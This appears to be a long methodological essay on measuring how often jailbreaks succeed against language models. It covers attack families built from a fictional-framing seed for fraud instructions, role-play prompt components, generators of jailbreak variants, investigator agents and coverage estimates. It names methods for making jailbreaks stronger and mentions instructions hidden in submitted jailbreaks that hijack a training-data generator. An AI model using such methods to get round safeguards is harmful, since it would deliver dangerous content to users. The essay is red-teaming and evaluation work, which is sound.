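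Commercial models' responses to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero, as they did for the small models Larsen tested. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero, and the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company should test Model A at the temperature its customers will get, and set the judge's temperature to zero to minimize the variation the judge adds.

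A few tries can make a prompt look more or less effective than it is. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one in five prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten answers. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row, so a team that tries it only three times might discard it.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend running the plain request with the same settings and number of tries to show how much the jailbreak wording adds. In the invented example, the seed works on 70 of 100 new tries and the plain request on none, so the tester has found a real effect. A seed that worked once in 100 tries might still matter for a product with millions of conversations, but testers would struggle to learn anything from changing its features.

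### Finding the features that matter

Programmers face a similar task when a program crashes on a long input. In delta debugging, a tool removes parts of the input, reruns the program, and keeps each removal that still produces the crash. It stops when removing any single remaining part would prevent the crash. *DDOR* (2026) uses this technique on harmless prompts that a model refuses, to isolate the words that trigger the refusal.

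The company can do the same with its seed, except that one run per version is not enough, because Model A's answers are random. It needs a success rate for each version. The tester makes one change at a time and sends each version 100 times:

| Change to the seed | Successes in 100 tries (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| New names, place and period | 68 |
| Half the length | 66 |
| Spanish instead of English | 65 |
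| Same content spread over three turns | 72 |
| Screenplay instead of novel | 48 |
| Request for the second kind of fraud | 17 |
| No fictional scene | 0 |

The first four changes make little difference, and gaps this small could be chance. The fictional scene is essential. The type of fiction matters somewhat, and the base request matters a great deal.

Testing one change at a time can miss how strongly features work together. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions, and tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests. Averaged over three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the plain requests produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Adding only the persona raised this rate by 3.7 points, only the scenario by 5.4, and only the instructions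 by 12.5. The complete prompt raised it to 80.2%, compared with the 35.5% expected if the separate effects added up. When the scenario was already present, adding the instructions raised the rate by 46.5 points.

Removing parts from the complete prompt is better at revealing this kind of dependence, but it can miss features that matter. If either of two features is enough to make the jailbreak work, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Testing every combination avoids both errors, but the number of versions grows quickly, from eight for three features to 1,024 for ten. The team can test every combination of just the few features it suspects of interacting.

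### Writing the definition

The tester now knows enough to describe the family in writing. The definition states what every member must contain, what may vary, and which similar prompts don't belong. Two possible definitions for the same seed are:

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Must stay fixed | A scene from a novel in which one character explains the scheme to another | Any piece of fiction that would have to contain the forbidden information |
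| Base request | First kind of fraud only | Both kinds, with equal weight |
| Wording and length | May vary | May vary |
| Language | English | Any language Model A supports |
| Number of turns | One | One to three |
| Outside the family | Screenplays, games, other requests | Hypothetical questions, personas without a story |
| Success rate (invented) | 60% | 30% |

To get these rates, the company tests new prompts in four groups. Prompts framed as scenes from a novel succeed on 60% of tries for the first kind of fraud and 15% for the second. Those framed as other fiction succeed on 40% and 5%. The narrow definition covers only novel scenes about the first kind of fraud, so its rate is 60%. The broad definition weights all four groups equally, so its rate is 30%, assuming that language and number of turns have no effect. Both rates are below the seed's 70%, as expected, because a search for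 a working prompt favors wordings that work better than average.

Published results show even larger differences. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested 36 configurations of an attack that writes the request in a code. On one open model, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of requests, but the average across all 36 was 15.9%. In six of the 36, including the best one, the code left every letter unchanged, so the request was not disguised. Those six average 66%, and the other thirty average 6%. Someone who defines the family as "requests written in code" would have good reason to exclude the six, and would then report a best result of 28% instead of 81%.

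The prompts included in a family's definition can affect results more than the people doing the testing. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model to red-teaming results and found much more variation between prompts than between participants. Its estimates imply that switching from an average prompt to one a standard deviation above average would raise a 50% chance of success to about 87%, while the same step between participants would raise it to about 66%.

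A colleague should be able to apply the family's definition without running the model. To check this, two people can sort the same 50 prompts separately and see where they disagree. The definition also must not mention success. "Fictional framings that get past Model A's refusals" have a success rate of 100% by definition, and a team can make the same error by dropping failed variants on the grounds that they "weren't really the same trick".

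### Choosing before seeing the results

Once the four group results are in, an engineer who wants more time for retraining can honestly argue for the narrow definition, and a manager who wants to release the model can honestly argue for the broad one. The company can avoid this argument by writing down its chosen definition, with a date, before it measures the family's success rate.

The team needs the results of the feature tests to write a sensible definition, but it should leave them out of the rate, which should come from new prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues did something similar in later experiments that edited the models' internal activity. They chose their comparisons and settings on about a quarter of the requests and fixed them before testing on the rest.

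How broad the family should be depends on what the company wants to know. The narrow family is enough to check whether a patch stops the prompt that the tester reported. The company needs the broad family to judge whether retraining has worked against fictional framing in general, since Model A might learn to refuse scenes for a novel and still write the screenplay.

Comparing Model A with Model B is harder. The tester found the seed by attacking Model A, so a family built closely around that seed will tend to make Model A look worse, even if the two models are equally vulnerable to fiction. Defining the family broadly reduces this bias, but only if the variants don't all resemble the seed. Adding a seed found by attacking Model B for the same length of time would help more.

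When no definition is clearly right, the company can name one as its main measure and report the other too. It should also label every variant with its type of fiction, base request, language, length and number of turns. Someone who prefers a different definition can then recalculate the rate from the same results, if the test included enough of the kinds of prompts that definition covers.

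## Generating variants from the seed

The company has a seed that works on about 70% of tries and a written definition of its family, but it still needs a few hundred prompts to send to Model A. The tester could write them by hand, but this would be slow, and the tester would probably reuse the same few plots. A generator, usually a language model with instructions, can produce them in an afternoon. The choice of generator affects the measured rate, because that rate is an average over the prompts the generator writes.

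| Generator | Input | Output | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | The seed | The same request in other words | Changes the meaning, or hardly changes the text |
| Request swapper | The seed and a list of base requests | The same trick with other requests | Loses the forbidden request |
| Feature grid | Features and their possible values | One or more prompts per combination | Includes combinations nobody would write |
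| Trained sampler | A response the team wants to provoke | Prompts likely to provoke it | Repeats one strategy |
| Scenario writer | A description of a behavior | Whole conversations | Covers a narrow range of situations |

### Rewording the seed

The team paraphrases a seed by asking a language model to reword it without changing its meaning. They often also specify the kind of change, such as a more formal tone or shorter sentences. The trick and the base request stay the same, so any difference in success comes from the wording or from chance.

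Researchers have studied the effect of wording mostly on exam questions, where each question has one right answer. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model reword MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and gave the original and reworded questions to 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, while rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.64. Some of the larger drop may come from questions that the synonyms damaged. In the paper's example, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although the rewording model had instructions to keep technical terms.

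In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on mathematics and exam questions, with about 20 rewordings per question. Phi-4 answered 93.4% of grade-school math problems correctly in their original wording. It answered 99.2% correctly in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all models and question sets, the gap between the last two measures averaged 74.7 points.

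That gap depends heavily on the number of wordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly would get all 21 wordings of a problem right only 34% of the time. The effects of single changes are easier to interpret. Adding blank space turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% into wrong ones. The most damaging changes were largely the same across models, so a test that relies on one kind of rewording could shift most models' scores in the same direction. Testing a single rewording per problem revealed only 30% of the problems on which the full set changed a model's result, while testing ten revealed 93%.

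Wording matters less when a score averages over many topics. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 open models on MMLU using 100 prompt templates. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. The differences were much smaller when averaged over all subjects, because a template that did well in one subject often did worse in another. The company therefore has a reason to test many base requests, even if it mainly cares about wording.

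Newer models can also be sensitive to rewording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the structural novelty of models' writing. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the standard instructions and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. No other model tested changed as much, so the result is not typical, but it shows that a starting prompt can score outside the range of its paraphrases.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) detects this by checking whether the score on the original questions lies above, within or below the middle half of the scores on paraphrased ones. The company can run the same check on its seed, which will often score above its paraphrases. The gap shows how much of the seed's success depends on its exact wording.

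These percentages do not carry over to jailbreaks, because answering an exam question is a different task from refusing a request. Thakur and colleagues say they do not know whether open-ended tasks behave the same way. The results do show that a rate estimated from a single wording is unreliable.

### Keeping the trick and changing the request

Paraphrases of the seed all ask for the same kind of fraud. To learn whether fictional framing works for other requests, the company has to keep the fiction and replace the request. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) introduced a procedure for this called jailbreak proliferation. A language model receives an observed jailbreak and a different forbidden request. It summarizes the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to the new request. The researchers used six attack strategies, including ciphers, nested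 scenarios and gradually escalating conversations, and made 1,000 generation attempts for each, spread evenly over the harmful requests.

They wanted the variants for training defenses. They proposed accepting that new jailbreaks will keep appearing, watching for them, and blocking each whole class after seeing a few examples. The best of their five defenses was a classifier trained on the variants and harmless prompts. After observing one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of the strategies, such as a different cipher. Much of the benefit came from the number of variants. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the classifier trained on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, and about 1.3% when it trained on variants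 from the full 1,000 generation attempts per strategy.

Both reductions are large, but about 0.4% of the original success rate remained on the familiar attacks and 6.4%, or 16 times as much, on the altered ones. A test containing only familiar attacks would have missed most of the remaining weakness. Even the familiar attacks were new prompts, which the researchers produced by running the attack methods again on requests that did not appear in training. A company that checks its repair with more output from the generator that supplied the training prompts is probably using an even easier test.

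The variants also can't be used to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in real use, because the researchers chose the six strategies and gave each the same number of attempts, regardless of what attackers were using at the time. This is sensible for training a classifier, which needs examples of both rare and common attacks.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted this method for its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and that OpenAI has proposed similar systems run by AI agents. The paper also found that instructions hidden in a submitted jailbreak can take over the generator and corrupt the training data. A team that collects seeds from users should therefore read the variants its generator produces from them.

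### Combining features from a grid

A request swapper changes one feature and leaves the rest to the language model, which may set most of its stories in the same few places. For more control, the team can list the features from its family definition and request a prompt for each combination of values. If the company's broad family has four types of fiction, 20 base requests, two lengths, three languages, and one, two or three turns, there are 1,440 combinations. Public test sets have used similar ideas. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), SORRY-Bench covers a detailed list of unsafe requests in varied linguistic forms, and WildJailbreak includes prompts built from tactics found in real use.

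Each variant from a grid comes with its labels, so the team can see what it has tested. But some combinations make no sense. Thakur and colleagues avoid the most obvious ones by attaching conditions to each change, so their software converts units only in problems that contain units. Other combinations make sense but would never occur to a user. A grid also gives a rare combination as many prompts as a common one, so the company will have to correct for this with weights.

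Running every combination 100 times would take 144,000 tries. Maia Polo and colleagues worked on a similar problem with two features, the template and the question. Their procedure repeatedly picks a template with the fewest tests so far and pairs it with one of the least-tested questions. A completely random choice would leave some templates with hardly any tests. A statistical model then estimates the results for the untested pairs. In its simplest form, the chance that template i succeeds on question j is

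p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the strength of the template and βⱼ the difficulty of the question. For the company, i would be a fictional framing and j a base request. A framing with strength 1 would work on 73% of tries for a request of difficulty 0, and on 27% for a request of difficulty 2. A framing with strength −1 would work on 27% and 5%. With versions of this model, the researchers could estimate the spread of MMLU scores across 100 templates for about the cost of testing two templates in full.

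The formula assumes that framings rank in the same order of strength for every request. This is doubtful for jailbreaks, since a novel may suit one request and a fairy tale another. It was already a simplification for exam questions, where the ranking of the templates varied considerably between subjects. The company can check the assumption by running some of the combinations whose results the model estimated and comparing the actual results with the estimates.

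### Training a model to find prompts

A grid contains only tricks somebody has already thought of. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to find others. This investigator model receives a response, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and writes a prompt likely to make the target model produce it.

The researchers first collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target's responses and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. The investigator then wrote plausible prompts, but they often failed to elicit the wanted responses. In the second stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for each response, and training favored those that made the response more probable. After this, the investigator tended to use one strategy, such as telling the target to repeat the wanted text.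 To get more variety, the researchers trained further versions in a third stage, with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions were likely to write, and pooled all the versions.

The training objective has three parts:

R + β₁H(p) − β₂H(p, m).

Here p is the investigator's distribution of prompts, and m stands for the target model's probabilities. R is the average log-probability of the wanted response, H(p) is larger when the prompts are more varied, and H(p, m) is larger when they are unlike text that the target would write. If both weights, β₁ and β₂, equal 1, the best possible investigator draws each prompt x for a response y with a probability proportional to

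m(x) · m(y | x).

This is how common the prompt is, multiplied by how often it leads to the response. By Bayes' rule, the result is the distribution of prompts given the response. It may not be the distribution the company needs, because m(x) measures how common a prompt is in the target model's own text, which may differ greatly from what its users send.

The weights also affect which prompts the investigator writes. In one experiment the researchers set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which favors prompts that work over prompts that are common. Suppose prompt A is 100 times as common as prompt B, but A works on 10% of tries and B on 90%. With both weights at 1, the ideal investigator would write A about 11 times as often as B. With 0.6 and 0.1, it would write B about 18 times as often as A. That would make it more useful for finding strong jailbreaks, but its output would misrepresent which prompts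 cause most of the failures.

Even a perfect sample of the prompts that cause a failure can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the prompts that don't cause it. The success rates that Li and colleagues report also depend on how they chose prompts. Their investigator reached a 100% success rate on 50 harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B, but it wrote 25 prompts for each request and the researchers used the most promising one. They also note that their judge produced some false positives. The company could still use an investigator to look for types of fiction missing from its grid, then test those types with prompts not selected for success.

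### Writing scenarios from a description

Another approach doesn't need a jailbreak to start from. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes a description of a behavior and measures how frequent and severe it is across automatically generated scenarios. A language model analyzes the behavior and proposes situations where it might occur. It then plays the user in a conversation with the target model and scores the transcript. The company could enter "gives usable fraud instructions inside a story" and receive a set of scored conversations, some of which might use kinds of fiction the tester had not considered.

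The frequency in Bloom's output is measured over scenarios the tool wrote, so it is not what the managers want. A different description or language model would yield different scenarios. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's results correlate strongly with their own labels and reliably separate ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. This is good evidence for the scoring, but it does not show that the scenarios resemble real use. Generated scenarios can also contain details that look artificial, and Anthropic notes that models can often detect from such details that they are being tested.

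The follow-up *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) turns the tool into a search for high-scoring conversations. It prompts the model that plays the user to maximize the judge's score and gives it the results of earlier attempts. It also shifts the target model's choice of words toward the behavior, within limits that keep the replies plausible for that model. On 100 scenarios about encouraging self-harm, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B averaged 23.5% of the maximum score when each scenario ran once. Keeping only the highest-scoring of several conversations per scenario raised the average to 51.0%, and the full method raised it to 100%, all without retraining the model. The method is meant to supply examples that developers can study and train against, so high scores suit its purpose, but they would be useless as estimates of how often the model encourages self-harm.

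### Checking the variants

Every generator produces some unusable prompts. Peng and colleagues print two of theirs. In one, a request for ways to break into a secure network became a request for ways to ensure secure access to it. In the other, a request for a bomb made from household items became a request for a device to warn the community in an emergency. A third example, which they present as faithful, is labeled as an identity-theft request but is about suicide, perhaps because of a mix-up in the appendix.

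Such prompts can bias the rate in either direction. If Model A helpfully explains the warning device, a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will raise the rate, while a judge that compares the answer with the original request for a bomb will record a failure and lower the rate.

The first check is therefore whether a variant still has the right intent. Thakur and colleagues had a second language model decide whether a reader who had never seen the original problem would reach the same answer from the reworded one. The company could similarly check whether someone who reads only the variant can tell which base request it contains. Automatic checks make mistakes, though. The paper's example of the most damaging kind of rewording is an abridged math problem that shows only questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. If the full reworded problem also left out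 the measurements, Phi-4 was right and the check had failed. The researchers did not compare the checker's judgments with human ones, so the company should have people read a sample of both the accepted and the rejected variants.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested whether models refuse one phrasing of a harmless request and accept another. They generated five variants of each of 2,000 prompts. They kept a variant only if its similarity in meaning to the original was at least 0.60, where 1 means identical, to remove prompts whose meaning had changed, and its character overlap was at most 0.90, to remove trivial edits. These thresholds would need adjusting for jailbreaks, because a request to commit fraud and a request to prevent it can score as very similar, and because the meaning has to change when the company swaps the base request.

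The team also has to check that each variant still fits the family's written definition. If that definition requires a fictional scene, a variant that asks for fraud instructions without one has the right intent but belongs in another test.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot, because two variants can differ from the seed and still be almost identical to each other. If the company's generator writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper 40 times, that story can dominate the result. For an experiment with a judge model, Maia Polo and colleagues generated 10,000 versions of a prompt and reduced them to 100 by deleting those that were too similar. After this kind of deletion, though, a plot that users send often will count only once until the company weights the variants by real use.

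The team should run all these checks before sending the variants to Model A. Suppose 60 of 200 variants succeed, and a tenth of both the successes and the failures don't belong in the test. Removing all the invalid variants leaves 54 successes out of 180, or 30%. If the team checks variants only after a puzzling failure, it removes the 14 invalid failures but keeps the 6 invalid successes, which gives 60 out of 186, or about 32%. The bias is small here but would grow with the share of invalid variants.

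Finally, the team has to record what the generator refused to write, because a generator that refuses some kinds of request more than others biases the test. Huang and colleagues report that GPT and Claude models refused to generate jailbreak variants, so they used Google's Gemini, which lets users configure its safety filters. In the company's broad family, fictional framing works on 50% of tries for the first kind of fraud and 10% for the second. With 100 variants of each, the expected success rate is 30%. If the generator refuses to write 10 of the first kind and 60 of the second, the expected rate among the remaining 130 is 38%, because most of the missing variants are ones that Model A would have refused. The team can use the log to find these gaps and fill them with another generator or by hand.

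### Why the failed variants have to stay in

Estimating a success rate requires keeping the prompts that failed, though many teams would rather save only the ones that worked. The broad family has four equally large groups of prompts, with success rates of 60%, 40%, 15% and 5%, so the true average is 30%. If the company tries each variant once, keeps those that succeed and runs the test again with them, the expected result is 45%, because the groups with high success rates now make up most of the test. If the company instead tells the generator to rewrite each failure until it works, and counts only the final version of each prompt, the success rate on the first run will be 100%.

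Keeping only the variants that succeed on Model A also adds to the bias against it from starting with a seed found on it. Suppose Model B has the same average compliance rate, but which prompts work on it is unrelated to which work on Model A. Model B would still comply on about 30% of tries with the selected variants, while Model A would comply on 45%. To avoid this extra bias, the generator must not receive the tested model's responses while it is writing the test.

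Thakur and colleagues make the same complaint about prompt optimizers, which search for the wording that gives a model the highest score. They call this approach "search and discard". On 15 math problems with one model, the reported accuracies were 93.3% and 60.0% for two optimizers and 86.7% for the original wordings. The model solved 26.7% of the problems under every wording, and it solved each problem under at least one. Fifteen problems are too few to rank the methods, but neither optimizer's accuracy figure shows this range.

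If the company keeps every variant, it can report the whole distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a user with no such experience. In a jailbreak test, the median would describe an ordinary variant, and the 95th percentile would show what an attacker who is good at wording prompts might achieve. The highest measured rates are partly luck, so the team should retest those variants before reporting their rates.

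### Separate variants for the repair and the test

Once the engineers have a few hundred variants, they have to set some aside for testing before they train Model A on the rest. They can't use the training variants to test whether the training worked, because Model A may have learned to refuse only those particular stories.

A random split is not enough. If the generator wrote ten versions of a story, some would end up in the training set and some in the test. The team should instead keep related variants together and hold back whole groups. Peng and colleagues did this with base requests, so that no request appeared in both training and testing. The company could also hold back a type of fiction, such as fairy tales, and use a second generator for part of the test. After retraining, the results might look like this:

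| Variants in the test | Success rate after retraining (invented) |
|---|---|
| The ones used for training | 1% |
| New ones from the same generator, with the same types of fiction | 4% |
| Fairy tales from a second generator | 15% |

The first figure shows that the training had an effect, and the second shows that this effect extends to new stories of a familiar kind. The third best indicates what happens when a user tries a different kind of story, but it can't show whether the fairy tales or the second generator caused the difference.

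A held-out test also becomes less reliable if engineers keep adjusting the training to its results, as happened with the models that rewrote their own instructions and reused the same 16 test items. Publishing the prompts is also risky because, as Anthropic points out, evaluations can end up in new models' training data.

The company can limit both problems by keeping the test private and saving the whole procedure, including the seed, the instructions, the generator's version and settings, and every rejected output. It can then produce a new set of variants for each release. New prompts from an old generator may still share its style, which Model A could have learned to recognize. For the final measurement before a release, the company should therefore add variants from a generator that was not used in training, and some that people wrote.

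## Checking how much of the family is covered

The company now has 500 variants that passed its checks, but they could all be of one kind. If the generator writes only crime novels, for example, fairy tales go untested. Coverage is the extent to which a test includes the different kinds of prompt in a family, whatever their proportions. Testers support claims of wide coverage with taxonomies, measures of how much their prompts differ, archives of strong prompts, and statistical estimates of what is missing. All of these can expose gaps, but a test that includes every kind of prompt can still give the wrong rate if the proportions are wrong.

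### Filling every cell of a taxonomy

A taxonomy sorts attacks into named categories, so a team can count how many categories its test includes. MLCommons, an industry association that publishes AI benchmarks, has built its jailbreak benchmark around a taxonomy. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) presented version 0.5. They applied widely known jailbreaks to harmful prompts balanced across types of hazard and measured the fall in the share of safe responses, which they call the Resilience Gap.

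Version 0.5 mostly grouped its jailbreaks under ad hoc labels. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can tell from such labels why a test includes some attacks and omits others. If a model scores better on a later version, it may have improved or may have faced an easier mix. Their version 0.7, a taxonomy without test results, sorts single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 narrower types called leaves, based on how the prompt manipulates the model. Each prompt goes into exactly one leaf, because counting it in several would inflate the coverage figures.

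To build the taxonomy, they collected attacks published between 2015 and 2025, drafted a tree, and revised it until every collected attack fitted one leaf. Filling the whole tree would therefore cover the kinds of attack they collected, but these may not be all the kinds that exist. They also excluded multi-turn conversations and prompts that mix several tricks without a dominant one. The second exclusion could be large, because *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, describes combining several techniques as the usual way to build a jailbreak.

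*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) is the first full test based on the taxonomy. The researchers applied 12 attacks to 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and sent the results to eight open models. They define "representative" coverage as at least one attack from every leaf, and acknowledge that this version doesn't achieve it. Since each attack belongs to one leaf, 12 attacks can cover at most 12 of the 17 leaves. The test included all eight categories until a problem with the judge forced the researchers to drop the only attack in "content framing and deception". Model A's novel scene arguably fits either that category or role-play, and only role-play has a published rate.

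A filled category may also contain only one attack, run at its most successful settings. For each attack, the researchers tried a range of settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept those with the highest success rates. The results for such a category don't show how its other attacks or settings would perform.

Taxonomies also differ in the cells they use. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, based on earlier taxonomies and 1,364 conversations from an exercise with 48 participants from a master's course. One family is persuasion, which includes false urgency and appeals to authority. The MLCommons taxonomy has no such family, so a test could cover every MLCommons category without trying to persuade the model.

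Filling cells is also becoming easier. *JailBound* (2026) trained a language model on about 100,000 examples to write a jailbreak for any given combination of attack type, risk category and domain. A team with such a generator can fill a large grid automatically, but it still has to check that the prompts match their labels, for example that a prompt filed under "fairy tale" is a fairy tale.

The company needs finer categories than these taxonomies provide, because its whole family would fall into only one or two of theirs. It can use the labels it already attaches to each variant. Fiction type, base request, length, language and number of turns give 1,440 combinations, so 500 variants leave at least 940 empty. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. The largest set of pairs here, four types of fiction with 20 base requests, has only 80 members, so 500 variants can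 easily cover every pair. Pairwise coverage can miss a weakness that appears only when three features occur together, so the team should also include any larger combinations that earlier tests gave it reason to suspect.

### Measuring the distance between variants

A team can also measure variety without naming categories. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually treat each list as an arrow and define the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. The average distance over all pairs of prompts measures the diversity of the set.

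The average distance between variants can be misleading. Suppose one test contains 250 versions of a lighthouse story and 250 of a space adventure. Versions of the same story are 0.05 apart, and the two stories are 0.8 apart, which gives an average of about 0.43. A second test spreads its 500 variants evenly over 60 stories, each 0.4 from the others. Its average is only about 0.39, so the test with two stories appears more diverse than the one with 60. Grouping the variants by similarity and counting the groups would avoid this mistake.

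Distance in meaning may also have little to do with what affects the model. In the tester's experiments, new names and a new setting barely affected the seed's success rate, but asking for the second kind of fraud, which may change only a few words, cut it sharply. A team that maximized distance could end up with hundreds of settings for the same request.

Embeddings are more useful for comparing the variants with prompts from another source. The company could ask people who haven't seen its 500 variants to write 100 fictional framings, then find the closest variant to each. If 30 have no close match, the team can read those 30 to find out what the generator missed.

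### Keeping one strong prompt per cell

Some search methods are designed for coverage from the start. Rainbow Teaming (2024) stores prompts in a grid, with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a chosen cell, and the new prompt replaces the one already there if a judge finds it more effective. The finished grid contains a strong prompt for as many cells as possible, which gives developers varied examples to train against.

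A full archive shows that at least one prompt works in every cell, but most prompts in a cell may still fail. If 5% of the variants in a cell succeed, a search that tries 50 unrelated ones has a 92% chance of finding at least one success. A cell where 60% of variants succeed will also end up with one working prompt, so the two cells look the same in the archive even though their success rates differ by a factor of 12.

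MLCommons introduced a milder form of this bias when it chose the most successful settings for each attack. The company can still use an archive to find weak spots, as long as it estimates each cell's rate from new variants that it hasn't selected for success.

### Estimating what the generator has not yet produced

Taxonomies and archives contain only categories that someone has thought of. To estimate how much is missing, the company can use a method that ecologists apply to species they haven't yet caught. According to IMAGINARY's *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula*, the cryptanalysts Alan Turing and I. J. Good discovered it during the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects their work to the German navy's Enigma cipher machine.

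The formula needs only two counts:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of items so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose the company sorts its 500 variants by plot and finds 60 groups, 15 of which contain a single variant. The chance that the next variant has a new plot is about 15/500, or 3%.

This works because a variant whose plot occurs only once would have been new if it had come last, after the other 499. That is true of 15 of the 500 variants, or 3%. If the variants are in random order, this share is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next variant will have a new plot.

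A related formula estimates that at least f₁²/(2f₂) kinds are missing, where f₂ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly twice. If ten of the company's groups contain exactly two variants, the estimate is 225/20, so the generator can probably produce at least 11 or so more plots. Together, these make up only about 3% of its output. With these counts, the 3% is accurate to within a little over two percentage points.

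The estimate also depends on what the team counts as the same plot. If the team recognizes only four types of fiction and has many variants of each, no type appears only once and the estimate is zero. If it counts every difference in wording as a new plot, all 500 variants are unique and the estimate is 100%. The team should choose in advance a grouping rule that separates variants Model A might respond to differently.

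Software testers use the same method in fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for species, where each species is a piece of code or a path through the program. Methods from ecology can then estimate how many species exist, how much more testing would find another 10% of them, and how likely the next input is to reach a new one. In a preliminary study, the estimates performed well even for AFL, a fuzzer that adapts its inputs to earlier results and so doesn't sample at random.

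*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) relates this to bugs. The residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a bug. It is at most the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input reaches new code. That is at most the coverage rate, the expected number of new pieces of code per input. The coverage rate can be much higher than the discovery probability. If one input in 100 opens a module with 20 new pieces, the discovery probability is 1% but the coverage rate is 0.2. The company avoids this complication by giving each variant a single plot.

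However, the link between new code and new bugs doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. It assumes that new bugs turn up only in code that earlier inputs haven't reached. Model A's answers are random and depend on wording, so a plot that failed five times may work on the sixth try. The 3% is the chance of a new plot, and the chance of a new successful prompt could be much higher.

The estimate also applies only to this generator with these instructions. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues make a similar point in *Reachable Coverage* about fuzzers, which cannot find bugs in code they cannot reach. If the company's generator never writes in verse, another 5,000 variants might bring the estimate down to 0.1%, but a customer could still send a prompt in verse. In the invented comparison, 30% of the prompts written by people had no close match among the variants, compared with the 3% estimated for the generator's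 next output.

Even for the generator, the figure holds only while the procedure stays the same. If the team shows the generator the 60 existing plots and asks for something different, the next variant is much more likely to be new. The company would have to apply the formula to a random sample of customers' prompts to learn how often they use plots it hasn't seen.

### Comparing the best, average and combined results

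An attacker can also try several versions of a trick, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes two measures that show how much a report of only the best version leaves out. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average:

VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting:

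UC = |⋃ S(v)| / |P|,

where S(v) is the set of requests that succeed under setting v, the union runs over all tested settings, and P is the set of all requests in the test. In the earlier example with ten requests and three framings, where the best framing worked on 40% of requests and the average was 30%, the VSM is 0.25 and the UC is 80%.

The researchers applied both measures to 100 harmful requests, using two attacks. In one, a second model rewrites the prompt in response to the target's answers. They tried three templates, each with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, for a total of nine settings. The other attack, which writes requests in a code, had 36 settings.

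| Attack and target model | Best setting | Mean | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the best code setting scores far above the average but still below the 100% that an attacker could reach by trying every setting. The models tested are small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers left out the leading commercial models because testing every setting on them would have cost too much, so the gaps may not be the same size for those models.

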